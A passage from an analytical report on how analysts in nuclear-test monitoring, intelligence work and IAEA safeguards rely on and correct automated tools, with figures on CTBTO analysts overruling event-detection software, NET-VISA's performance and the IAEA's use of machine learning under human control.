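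Before the course, the analysts were right about 72% of the time, roughly the same as members of the public in earlier research. Kamali and colleagues report that the course raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall, with gains of 14 points on real images and 4 on AI-generated ones, though the 4-point gain was not statistically significant. They conclude that the course chiefly helped analysts recognise real images as real. This would be valuable, because earlier courses had often made people more suspicious of everything. One raised detection of fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5.

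The paper's own figures don't support that conclusion. The researchers divided the images into two sets. One group of analysts saw set A before the course and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The regression coefficients imply these accuracy rates:

| Images | Group | Before the course | After the course | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | A first | 67% | 63% | −4 |
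| Real | B first | 61% | 71% | +10 |
| AI-generated | A first | 78% | 84% | +6 |
| AI-generated | B first | 77% | 87% | +10 |

The reported gain of 14 points on real images is one group's change (+10) minus the other's (−4). But both groups took the course, so the subtraction removes the effect of training, and the remainder mostly reflects set A being easier than set B. Averaging the two changes cancels out the difference in difficulty and gives a gain of about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI-generated ones, or about 5.5 overall instead of 9.

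A separate analysis in the paper, which does average the two groups, is consistent with this. Sensitivity (d′) rose by a statistically significant 0.36. The analysts also became slightly more likely to call an image AI-generated, though that shift could be chance. The course seems to have made analysts better at telling real and AI-generated images apart, mainly by helping them spot fakes, without making them worse at recognizing real ones, as earlier courses did. Some of the gain may come from practice, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

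Too much suspicion is harmful because most photographs that reach an analyst are probably genuine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs are AI-generated and analysts perform as they did in the experiment.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 50 | 39 | 43 |
| Real photographs rejected, out of 950 | 342 | 314 |
| Share of "fake" verdicts that are right | 10% | 12% |

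Even after the course, these analysts would reject a third of the genuine photographs. Rejecting a whistleblower's picture of an undeclared tunnel would do as much damage as a detector's miss. A state accused of cheating could also cite the analysts' doubts to dismiss real evidence. Accepting a fake can do harm too. In December 2025 a fake image of a damaged bridge led Britain's Network Rail to halt trains for a safety inspection.

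The table probably overstates the number of rejections. About half of the experiment's images were fake, and the prevalence effect suggests that analysts would say "fake" less often if fakes were rare, so they would reject fewer real photographs but miss more fakes. An organisation could check this by repeating the test with a realistic share of fakes.

The gains also varied with experience. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics started at 63% and improved by about 9 points, while those with more than a year of it started at 74% and improved by 2. Each group had only about ten people, so these figures are rough, but a short course may be most useful for beginners.

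Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long the improvement lasts. The test images came from 2024 generators, and a course based on visible flaws will need new examples as generators improve. The experiment didn't include an automated detector, so it can't show whether people who learn to spot fakes also become better at judging a detector's flags.

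### Language models and how juniors learn

A language model can influence an analyst earlier than a flag does, because it can suggest what the question is and which explanations to consider. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a June 2026 research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that this changes how analysts reason. Analysts may give too much weight to a model's fluent, confident explanations, some of which are wrong, and may accept a draft uncritically under time pressure. If many analysts use the same model, they may converge on the most common interpretation and lose the dissent that intelligence agencies try to encourage.

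Pfaff is also concerned about how junior analysts learn. They develop judgment partly by discussing problems with mentors, and a model that supplies a finished argument can cut that discussion short.

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, describe how automation could weaken analysts' expertise. They interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts about a memorable task. The analysts had learned what was normal in their field by reading large numbers of routine reports, which helped them notice anything unusual. They had also learned what strong evidence looks like by defending their conclusions to colleagues. Software that extracts names and places from reports saves reading time, but an analyst who no longer reads the reports may lose the background knowledge needed to notice what the software left out.

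Two people in Dorton's sample said they had seen colleagues who had come to depend on an AI system, no longer kept up the knowledge it replaced, and couldn't recognise when it was wrong.

None of these sources measures an effect. Pfaff presents an argument, Hepenstal and colleagues draw a design lesson from six interviews, and Dorton's two interviewees were describing other people. The concern is still reasonable because the cadets' results fit the idea that people who can do a task themselves are harder to mislead. A department could test it by having some new analysts read full reports and others read machine summaries for six months, then giving both groups the same task, with errors to find and no machine help.

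Pfaff recommends that analysts mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe their prompts, and that agencies use several models as well as human judgment and examine how AI contributed to mistaken assessments. Marking AI content and describing prompts would help a reviewer see where to check, but this records the model's influence only after the analyst has seen the output. In safeguards work, an analyst could also write down the question and at least one explanation before consulting the model about, say, an unexpected building. If analysts behave like the veterinary radiologists, this would protect them against the model's mistakes but also make them slower to accept its good ideas, so someone else should review the suggestions they reject.

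## Test-ban analysts who correct automatic event lists

The organisation that monitors nuclear testing publishes much more about how often its analysts overrule software than intelligence agencies, which publish very little. Its analysts have corrected a machine-made list of events every day since 1999, and its databases keep both the original and corrected lists.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force yet, but a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network. Some stations record ground motion, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By August 2025 the commission had 220 seismic and acoustic stations, about 96% of the planned number, according to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham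 in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*. The commission's International Data Centre turns these stations' records into lists of events, most of which are earthquakes.

### From ground motion to a reviewed bulletin

Software first examines each station's record separately and marks a detection when the signal suddenly rises above its recent average. A program called Global Association then searches for detections at different stations that a single event could have caused, given how fast waves travel through the Earth. The centre has run this program with only minor changes since 2001.

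In *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, Qorbani, Wang and colleagues describe the automatic event lists, called Standard Event Lists (SELs).

| List | When it is ready | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic list (SEL1) | After 1 hour | Events from the primary seismic stations and the ocean stations |
| Second automatic list (SEL2) | After 4 hours | Adds infrasound and data requested from auxiliary seismic stations |
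| Third automatic list (SEL3) | After 6 hours | Adds data that arrived late |
| Analysts' full bulletin (Late Event Bulletin, LEB) | During human review | Every event that analysts keep or add |
| Reviewed bulletin (Reviewed Event Bulletin, REB) | Within 10 days | Events from the full bulletin with strong enough evidence, including at least three primary stations |

Analysts start from the third automatic list. They delete false events, correct the arrival times of waves, and separate events that the software merged. They then open a tool that suggests missed events, search the recordings by eye for more, and check the result.

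Between June 1999 and May 2023 the software proposed about 1.27 million events, roughly 145 a day. Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the work is beyond the capacity of the analysts' unit, so the centre often brings in two outside helpers. Once the treaty is in force, the deadline for the reviewed bulletin will shrink from ten days to two. The smallest events take the most work. According to *International Data Centre* (2012), analysts spent at least half their working time searching for a third station to confirm these events and checking alternative explanations.

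These analysts decide whether an event is real, not whether it was a nuclear explosion. Real events are common, so the prevalence effect should be weaker than in the rare-target searches in earlier sections. A search for nuclear tests alone would have had almost nothing to find, because the only known tests since 1998 are North Korea's six between 2006 and 2017. The automatic system detected all six.

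### How often analysts overrule the software

Analysts reject about 43% of the events on the third automatic list each year, according to *The Iterative Processing Framework*, a Sandia study by Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues. Analysts also add events the software missed. These additions grew from about 10% of the full bulletin in 2001 to about 30% in 2017.

The increase doesn't show that the software got worse, because the network also grew over those years and picked up more small events. Infrasound, which joined the routine bulletins in 2010, added a new kind of event that takes analysts a lot of time.

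The rejection and addition percentages can't be added together, because rejections are a share of the automatic list and additions are a share of the finished bulletin. Over 25 years, the automatic lists contained 1.27 million events. If analysts rejected 43% of them, about 724,000 survived. The finished bulletins contain 945,000 events, so analysts must have added about 221,000, or 23% of the total. That share falls between the 10% added in 2001 and the 30% added in 2017.

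The first automatic list does worse, partly because the software has less data after one hour than after six. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, found that more than 58% of the events on this list had no counterpart in the analysts' full bulletin. The researchers matched two versions of an event only if the two were within 5 degrees and 60 seconds of each other, so an event that an analyst moved further counts as false.

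Cohen and colleagues also explain that analysts recognise many false events by checking for stations that should have detected them but didn't. The Global Association software uses only the stations that detected something. If a sensitive station near a supposed magnitude 4 event recorded nothing, the software has probably combined unrelated signals.

The researchers built this reasoning into a filter that removes 59% of the false events while keeping 95% of the real ones. A version that is harder to interpret removes 72%. Neither uses an event's location directly in the final decision, because a state could exploit a rule that tended to reject events in certain places.

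A filter that keeps 95% of real events still deletes the other 5%. The researchers tested the filter on 61,658 events from one year. If 42% of those were real, as in the whole data set, the simpler version would delete about 21,000 false events and 1,300 real ones. Analysts would have to find those 1,300 by scanning, with nothing on the screen to prompt them. The filter would replace many commission errors that people can easily avoid with a smaller number of possible omission errors.

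Showing analysts the score without deleting anything would avoid this. In a conference abstract, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues report that when events that analysts had kept scored low, the data often needed correcting. The same events scored much higher in the analysts' full bulletin.

### Why counts of added events differ

Each event has an identification number, which stays the same when an analyst changes the event's time or place. In *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023) searched the full bulletins from January 2010 to November 2022 for numbers that were not on the third automatic list. They found 167,966 such events, which was 27% of all events and about 36 a day. The abstract for the same talk, *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives about 20% for this method.

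Wang and colleagues also used a program that pairs events by time, place and magnitude rather than by identification number. By that method, 36% of the events were additions.

One likely reason for the gap is that an analyst can keep an automatic event's number but move the event so far that the program no longer matches it to the original. The first method then counts the change as a correction, and the second counts it as one rejected event and one added event. The program also works less well on events without a standard magnitude, such as those recorded only by infrasound, and Wang and colleagues report that most added events are infrasound events.

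Identification numbers show whether an analyst started from the machine's suggestion, which a verification body needs to know to judge how much its analysts depend on software. Matching shows whether the suggestion was close to the final answer, which the body's software developers need to know.

Ali and Alamneh report in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* that events analysts found by scanning, with or without a tool's help, make up about 17% to 21% of the bulletin. Most of these events are below magnitude 4.

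The software can also miss larger events. Wang and colleagues describe a magnitude 4.4 event near the coast of Chile that eight seismic stations detected. The software included it in the first automatic list but dropped it from the second and third. It had identified the type of wave correctly at only one of the eight stations. Analysts start from the third list, so they had no automatic event to correct and rebuilt it by hand. A short list of events dropped between versions would be an easy way to prompt them in such cases.

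Analysts also change many details of the events they keep. Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues, in *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis*, studied detections from one group of seismic stations in 2023. Analysts renamed the wave type in about 33% of the detections, shifted the arrival time by more than two seconds in 26%, and removed 14% from the events the software had assigned them to. Each percentage has a slightly different base, but the analysts were clearly not just approving the list.

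Frequent overrides show that analysts notice many of the software's errors, but this doesn't prove good judgment. Analysts may also reject real events, and the overrides don't show how many events both the analysts and the software miss.

### NET-VISA and the button

A CTBTO workshop on machine learning in March 2009 led to a new program, NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis). It does the same job as Global Association, using the same detections, but it uses probabilities. For each possible event, it compares how likely the detections would be if the event had happened with how likely they would be if it hadn't, taking into account stations that recorded nothing.

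The developers first tested NET-VISA offline. Analysts reviewed its results for 27 hours of data, and the developers later ran it on all of 2013. It missed fewer events than Global Association, but the centre was cautious about replacing a program that several teams relied on every day. Instead, it added a button for analysts to press after they review the third automatic list. The button shows them only the NET-VISA events that they haven't already dealt with.

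Two analysts tried this on a few days of data before it went into use.

| Test | Extra events shown | Judged valid | Strong enough for the reviewed bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days with finished bulletins | 116 | 42 (36%) | 6 |
| Five days, with events found by scanning taken out | 177 | 75 (42%) | 33 |

In the first test, the analysts, Global Association and the older scanning tool had all missed the 42 valid events. That is 14 a day, two of them strong enough for the reviewed bulletin. The second test imitated a routine in which analysts press the button before they scan, so they would have found some of the 75 events anyway.

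The analysts rejected most of the tool's suggestions, so they were not simply deferring to it. But they decided which events were valid after seeing those suggestions, and nobody checked their decisions independently, so some of the 42 could be commission errors.

Two analysts began using the button in daily work in July 2017, and all analysts have used it for data from 1 January 2018 onward. The centre then compared both automatic lists with the reviewed bulletin from July 2018 to July 2019.

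| Measure | Third automatic list | NET-VISA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: share of reviewed-bulletin events that the list contained | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Inconsistency: share of the list's events that are not in the reviewed bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA's list missed 14% of the reviewed events, and the standard list missed 30%. The two lists had similar rates of inconsistency. Both rates are higher than the 43% of events that analysts reject, partly because the reviewed bulletin leaves out real events that too few stations recorded.

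In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues estimate the effect on the analysts' output by comparing three periods of 1,200 days, two before the button was introduced and one after. The full bulletin grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day, and the number of events found by scanning rose by 17.9%. Other changes could have contributed, but the standard automatic list shrank slightly in the last period, so more earthquakes can't easily explain the increase.

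Ali and colleagues recommend swapping the two programs, so that analysts would start from NET-VISA's list and use Global Association for additional events. In a later study, Ali and Alamneh still recommend building NET-VISA into the automatic workflow. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) write in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that NET-VISA's events "are added to Standard Event Lists", so the centre may since have begun to do this.

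Swapping the order would probably save time, but the present order shows exactly which events the new tool contributes, because analysts finish with the old list before they see the tool's additions. It doesn't give analysts an independent first look, because they have already seen Global Association's list, whereas the radiologists in the experiments answered before seeing the software's output. The centre could save some time and still learn something about the new tool's contribution by swapping the order on randomly chosen days and comparing the finished bulletins.

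### Software that learns from corrected software

Each week, NET-VISA learns from the latest 60 days of the analysts' full bulletin. It estimates, for example, how large timing errors usually are and how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance. The developers chose 60 days by testing several periods, weighting a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one.

The analysts who wrote those bulletins had started from Global Association's list. If Global Association missed an event and no analyst found it by scanning, the event isn't in the bulletin. NET-VISA then treats the signals from that event as noise, and may overestimate how often the stations involved produce false detections. The analysts' omission error can therefore make NET-VISA slightly more likely to miss similar events.

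The same problem affects the test scores. They measure overlap with the reviewed bulletin, and the analysts who produced it started from the suggestions of the older program, Global Association. That should favour Global Association, which makes NET-VISA's lead more impressive. But analysts also accepted some NET-VISA events through the button, and those events raise NET-VISA's score.

To estimate this second effect, suppose the button added 4.6% to the reviewed bulletin, as it did to the full one, and that none of those events were on the standard list. Without them, NET-VISA's overlap would fall from 86.4% to about 85.7%, and the standard list's would rise from 69.8% to about 73%. NET-VISA's lead would shrink from nearly 17 percentage points to about 13, so the button explains only a small part of that lead.

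Since 2018, NET-VISA's training data has also included its own suggestions that analysts accepted. Shashkin and colleagues plan to train it on five to ten years of data, which should make it more consistent. A longer period would reduce the effect of any single mistake, but it wouldn't correct errors that analysts make year after year. The team's new quality measure also compares automatic bulletins with human ones.

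The circularity is limited because NET-VISA uses the physics of how waves travel, and what it learns from analysts is mostly how stations behave. It can therefore find events unlike those in the bulletins, as the 42 events in the first button test suggest.

The system also learns where earthquakes usually happen from a separate ten-year catalogue. This could be dangerous because it is meant to detect explosions in unexpected places, so the developers gave every location some probability. For North Korea's 2013 test, the unusual location barely reduced the event's score because the evidence from the stations was strong. A much weaker explosion at a new site would produce less evidence to outweigh its location.

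### Checks against independent records

One way to avoid this circularity is to test against events that the centre's analysts had no part in identifying. The International Seismological Centre, which collects earthquake data from around the world, publishes "ground-truth" events whose locations are accurate to within 5 kilometres. NET-VISA's offline list for 2013 contained more of these events than either the standard automatic list or the analysts' full bulletin. The analysts still found eight that both programs missed.

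This is stronger evidence than the overlap rates, but seismologists can locate an event that accurately only where there are good records nearby. The comparison is weaker evidence about remote regions, where a state might prefer to test.

In *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, Moore and Russell (2017) compared the lists with records from much denser networks in the western United States. They examined two weeks of aftershocks and other events in 2008.

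| List | Share of its events that were real | Share of all recorded events that it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Third automatic list | 51% | 6.4% |
| NET-VISA | 54.7% | 7.3% |
| Analysts' full bulletin | Nearly 100% | 9% |

The analysts removed almost all the false events and found some that the software had missed. The figures in the last column are low partly because the dense networks recorded many tremors too small for a sparse global network to detect. But Moore and Russell's program, which works directly with the recorded waves, found 19.3% of the events at the same accuracy as the automatic list. So the centre's stations had recorded traces of many events that neither its software nor its analysts reported.

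Tibi and colleagues used a third kind of check, a more complete bulletin compiled by an expert analyst and covering two weeks of May 2010. It contains 11,378 events, of which the centre's full bulletin had missed 9,802. The expert's bulletin includes every event in the centre's, so the comparison could not identify any false events in the centre's bulletin.

More surprisingly, the centre's bulletin missed more real events than the automatic list its analysts had started from. Since the analysts also added events, they must have dropped a fair number of real ones. They may have had good reason to, because removing a wrong detection from a small event can leave too few stations to meet the centre's rules, even if the event happened. But since the rejected events include real ones, the 43% rejection rate is not simply the software's error rate.

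### The 2024 comparison with an expert baseline

In September 2024 the CTBTO tested its analysts' work more directly. *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* (Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) describes how an experienced team, working independently several weeks later, produced its own bulletin for three days that the analysts had already covered.

| Measure | Target | Magnitude 4.0 and above | Magnitude 3.5 and above | All events |
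|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the baseline | | 63 | 169 | 238 |
| Events in the reviewed bulletin | | 62 | 172 | 251 |
| Baseline events also in the reviewed bulletin | At least 98% | 61 (96.8%) | 156 (92.3%) | 215 (90.3%) |
| Reviewed events not in the baseline | At most 4% | 1 (1.6%) | 16 (9.3%) | 36 (14.3%) |

The last percentage is 36 out of 251. The poster gives 16.7%, which doesn't match its own counts. The reviewed bulletin met the target for extra events only at magnitude 4.0 and above, and never met the target for matched events.

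At magnitude 4.0 and above, the centre fell one event short of 98%, since 62 matches out of 63 would have been enough. Three days of data are too few to tell whether it normally reaches that level. Saragiotis and colleagues argue that comparisons at low magnitudes are not meaningful, because the number of events grows quickly as magnitude falls. But they estimate that magnitude 3.5 can correspond to an unconcealed explosion of about 100 tons of TNT in hard rock. A miss rate of nearly 8% at magnitude 3.5 and above matters for a treaty that bans explosions of any size.

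The baseline can also be wrong. An event that appears only in the reviewed bulletin could be a false alarm that the first analysts accepted or a real event that the expert team overlooked.

Two incomplete lists can also be used to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose the teams worked independently, every event on either list is real, and all events are equally easy to find. The reviewed bulletin contained 90.3% of the baseline's events, so it should contain about 90.3% of all events. Since it lists 251 events, the total should be about 278. The two lists together contain 274 different events, so about four events are missing from both.

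That estimate is too low if the same events are hard for everyone, or if both teams started from the same automatic list and overlooked the same gaps in it. Saragiotis and colleagues don't say what the baseline team started from. In a future exercise, the CTBTO could give one team the recordings without any automatic list. That would be slow, but a few randomly chosen hours of recordings would show how many events people miss because the software didn't suggest them.

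### What the centre leaves to states

The reviewed bulletin gives the place and time of each event but doesn't identify which were explosions. After the centre releases it, another program removes events that look natural or non-nuclear, for example because they were very deep. Villagrán and colleagues report that the program typically removes about 32% of events. Another 14% are tested and kept, 19% have too little data to test, and 35% are below magnitude 3.5, the minimum for testing.

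The centre calculates one further measure, which compares two types of wave at nearby stations, but doesn't use it to remove events because the commission's working group decided that it could screen out an explosion. This cautious choice gives states a longer list of events but lowers the risk that software will hide an explosion from them.

The version of the bulletin with events removed has only 15 subscriptions, compared with 31 for the version with screening categories and 117 for the reviewed bulletin. This may reflect algorithm aversion, but a simpler possible explanation is that many users don't know what the screening program does, because the centre's training courses for national experts don't cover screening.

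Some states check the centre's work themselves. *Technical and scientific activities of the Belgian Data Centre* describes how, in 2024, Belgium's experts reviewed 325 measurements of radioactive particles that the international centre had flagged. They judged most irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest. A state without such experts depends much more on the centre's reports.

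The treaty leaves the final judgment on what an event was to its member states. Only a member state, not the software or the centre's analysts, can request an on-site inspection. It can base the request on the network's data, its own lawfully gathered technical intelligence, or both. An Executive Council of 51 member states then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of them must vote in favour. At the IAEA, by contrast, the agency's own staff plan many of the inspections.

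This arrangement limits the harm from a commission error, because even if analysts accept a false event, a state still has to request an inspection and persuade 29 others to support it. It gives much less protection against an omission error. If the bulletin omits an event, a state that relies on it has no reason to request an inspection, and a state with its own evidence must convince council members who can't find the event in the shared record.

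None of this machinery exists yet. The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Moore and Russell note that one reason given was the weakness of existing monitoring systems.

For now, the commission can only publish its analysis and share its data. When two tremors in Iran attracted attention in October 2024, the CTBTO said they were consistent with earlier earthquakes in the area and promised to give states data for "their own independent analyses".

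US Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno has claimed that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. The commission reported no seismic event that day consistent with a nuclear explosion. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives three possibilities: the explosion was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. Analysts can search the recordings again with more sensitive methods, which compare them with the waves from known events nearby. That could reveal an event the centre missed, but it can't rule out one too weak for the network to record. The treaty isn't in force, so the United States can't ask for inspectors to visit the site, and there is no Executive Council to vote on such a request.

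## IAEA safeguards and the choice of where to inspect

Unlike the test-ban data centre, the IAEA plans its own visits to nuclear sites, so a wrong or missing flag can directly change where inspectors go. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals.

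The 2,800 satellite images a year come to about eight a day, so a small team could open every one. This figure somewhat understates the satellite work, because analysts also use free services such as Google Earth. If each camera took one picture every ten minutes, an invented rate, the cameras would together produce about 74 million a year. The most important choice with satellite images is therefore which places to look at, while with camera records it is which frames a person sees.

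### From declarations to a conclusion

Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country. Many have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how it uses the information it collects. The largest part comes from states' own accounting reports, which had about 700,000 entries a year at that time. Staff check whether the shipments one facility reports sending match those another reports receiving. They then compare the declarations with inspectors' measurements, camera records, samples, scientific papers, trade data, satellite images and information that other states volunteer.

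For each state, a state evaluation group led by a country officer brings all this together. The group also writes an annual plan of activities and the state-level approach, which sets out what to check in that state and how often. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), several levels of senior management and a departmental committee review each approach before the head of the safeguards department approves it. Individual inspectors therefore have little say over which facilities the IAEA visits. Most of the discretion belongs to the group and to the people who write the rules it follows.

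The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state every year. For 2024 it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. This finding, known as the broader conclusion, covers both declared and undeclared material. For another 61 states with additional protocols, the agency could reach a conclusion only about declared material. A state can fail to receive the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. In a statement to the agency's Board of Governors, the EU regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to draw it for Ukraine, where conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material.

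The agency draws a conclusion once its staff have completed the necessary checks and found nothing they consider a concern. A wrong flag will probably prompt a question that the state can answer, but an omission error leaves no sign of trouble in the file and so supports the conclusion that nothing is wrong.

### How a flag reaches an evaluator or inspector

Suppose camera-review software marks a frame showing a fuel container in a place where the operator declared no movement. An inspector looks at the frame and checks it against the facility's records. If the movement remains unexplained, it becomes an anomaly, and the state evaluation group considers it alongside everything else known about the state. The agency then raises it with the state, by letter or during a visit.

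Open-source information goes through more steps. Software collects items automatically, and an analyst validates them. For an article about nuclear research, a specialist assesses whether the source is credible, the technical content makes sense, and the article matters for safeguards. The agency waits for this review before deciding whether to write to the state, send an inspector, or do nothing.

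If the specialist decides that an item isn't relevant, nobody evaluates it further. This keeps the files manageable, but it can exclude items that matter later. A purchase of special steel in March may seem irrelevant until a satellite image shows a new building in October. A department could guard against this by keeping discarded items searchable and having the evaluation group look at old ones again when new information arrives.

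The agency checks for false alarms well before it contacts a state. When a swipe sample from a facility contains particles that don't fit the declared activities, staff first look for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from another sample. The agency is also cautious about tips from other governments, some of which it has found not to be credible. Several people can dismiss a flag before it causes any embarrassment, so the Sandia group's advice to accept more false alarms suits these early stages.

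When information holds up, the IAEA always begins its follow-up by raising it with the state concerned. Most cases end there because the state's explanation satisfies the agency. But a state with something to hide learns what attracted attention and may have time to deal with it before an inspector arrives.

### Tools in use and tools still sought

The agency already uses machine learning, but mainly at the beginning of this process. By June 2025, according to its 2025 report, the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reported that this saved inspectors substantial time. Those are few facilities for an organisation with nearly 1,400 cameras.

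The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists capabilities for which the safeguards department wants outside money or expertise. The list is a good guide to what the department still lacks or has only in unsatisfactory form.

| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Finding objects in surveillance images | In use at a few facilities; a further detection algorithm is in preparation |
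| Collecting and prioritising open-source information | In use, with an analyst validating what the software collects |
| Reading declarations that arrive on paper | Introduced in 2024–25 to reduce manual data entry |
| Chatbot running on the department's own computers | In use, chiefly for administrative support |
| Robot that views spent fuel under water | Robot authorised; new computer-vision software under development |
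| Detecting changes across large collections of data | Improvement sought in January 2026 |
| Noticing that a state's nuclear industry has changed enough to need a new plan | Sought in January 2026 |
| Planning random inspections | Sought in January 2026 |

The role of AI in analysing satellite imagery is less clear. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the director general, Rafael Grossi, has included it among the safeguards tasks that AI already supports. But the agency's 2025 account of its satellite work describes radar images, more frequent coverage and quicker selection from suppliers' catalogues, and does not describe automatic detection. In January 2025 a workshop of outside experts and IAEA staff advised the department to develop internal benchmarks for testing satellite image models under safeguards conditions. AI may well help individual image analysts now, but there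 is little sign of a model that routinely screens the world for undeclared sites.

The tools in the last two rows of the table bear most directly on the choice of where to inspect. A system that detected a change in a state's nuclear industry would only prompt the evaluation group to reconsider its plan. But the group might come to rely on these alerts and leave an old plan in place because none had arrived. Neither tool is among the department's 17 top-priority capabilities, although general AI and analytics tools are.

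### What the agency reserves for people

The workshop's summary, the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, says that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions", that people must validate its output, and that safeguards processes must stay under human control. Grossi has similarly said that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right".

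The summary reports what participants concluded and isn't binding, but the department said it would use their ideas in writing its internal policies. A policy along those lines would still leave much unaddressed, because software that never recommends a conclusion can influence one by selecting which frames, articles and places people see. The Sandia participants made every final decision themselves, and many still missed the targets that the mock model had left unmarked.

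Human control of conclusions therefore also requires a rule for checking the material that software sets aside. Staff could check a random sample of unmarked camera frames, as with unflagged satellite images. Otherwise the department can't know whether the software, in saving time, skips important frames as well as empty ones.

The department evidently recognises that oversight of AI needs work. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* for its November 2026 safeguards symposium listed AI deployment under innovation, and oversight of AI tools throughout their working lives under resilience.

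### From fixed criteria to state-level approaches

The argument over how much judgment the agency's staff should exercise is much older than its AI tools. From the late 1980s, rules called the Safeguards Criteria specified how often inspectors should visit each type of declared facility and how much they should check there. For the most sensitive material, such as separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the agency aimed to detect the loss of enough for a bomb within one month. It allowed three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for material that needs more processing, such as low-enriched uranium.

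The Criteria treated facilities of the same type alike, whichever state they were in. They also cautiously assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. But the discovery of Iraq's undeclared weapons programme in 1991 showed that inspecting declared facilities on a schedule does little to find secret ones. The agency then began to evaluate each state as a whole. It introduced its first state-level approach in 2001 and had 53 by 2014.

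A state-level approach starts with acquisition path analysis, which identifies the technically possible ways a state could obtain material for a weapon. The 2014 document gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at another secret site. Evaluators set an objective for detecting each step, prioritize the objectives, and choose inspections and other measures to meet them.

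Two evaluators could easily set different priorities. From about 2012, Russia and other states objected that the new approach could be subjective or discriminatory. A state that powerful members disliked might get more inspections than a similar state with stronger allies, possibly because of intelligence from its rivals. In September 2012 the agency's General Conference of all member states asked the secretariat (the agency's staff under the director general) for an explanation.

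### The secretariat's reply

The secretariat reported in August 2013. Members still had questions, so it held six technical meetings between January and July 2014 and published the much longer supplementary document that August. Its answer had several parts. State-level approaches gave the agency no new legal rights. Path analysis considered what a state was technically able to do and made no judgment about its intentions. Evaluators could take account of six factors and nothing else:

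- the type of agreement in force and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state;
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities;
- the technical capabilities of its national or regional system for accounting for nuclear material;
- whether the agency can use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring;
- how the state and the agency cooperate on safeguards;
- the agency's experience of working in the state.

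The reply on legal rights was correct, but it didn't settle whether inspections were fair. The IAEA noted in 2014 that the maximum inspection effort an agreement allows at some types of facility is often much higher than the agency needs. Staff could therefore inspect one state far more than another without exceeding their rights in either.

The list of factors is a better safeguard, because it rules out political considerations and allows a reviewer to ask which factor justified a decision. Most of the evidence behind the factors is also easy to check. Cooperation, for instance, includes whether a state submits its reports on time, issues visas to inspectors and lets them take samples. The document specifies which stages of planning each factor may influence but doesn't assign weights, so evaluators must judge how much each fact should matter. Two evaluators may agree that a state's reports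 arrived three weeks late, yet one may blame an understaffed ministry while the other schedules an extra inspection.

The secretariat also set limits on discretion that should have reassured the objectors. For states without the broader conclusion, the old Criteria would remain the primary basis for work at declared facilities. Evaluators had the most freedom in states that already had the broader conclusion, where they would mostly use it to reduce inspections. A state that feared hostile treatment was therefore more likely to be inspected on the fixed schedule than at an evaluator's discretion, at least at its declared sites. Decisions about undeclared activity remained more open to judgment, because a schedule can't specify how to search for unidentified sites.

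### A standard procedure for every evaluation group

The agency has since replaced some of its evaluators' judgment with common rules. In 2019 it started a project to make its methods more consistent, and in 2024 it finalised a new procedure for states that have the broader conclusion.

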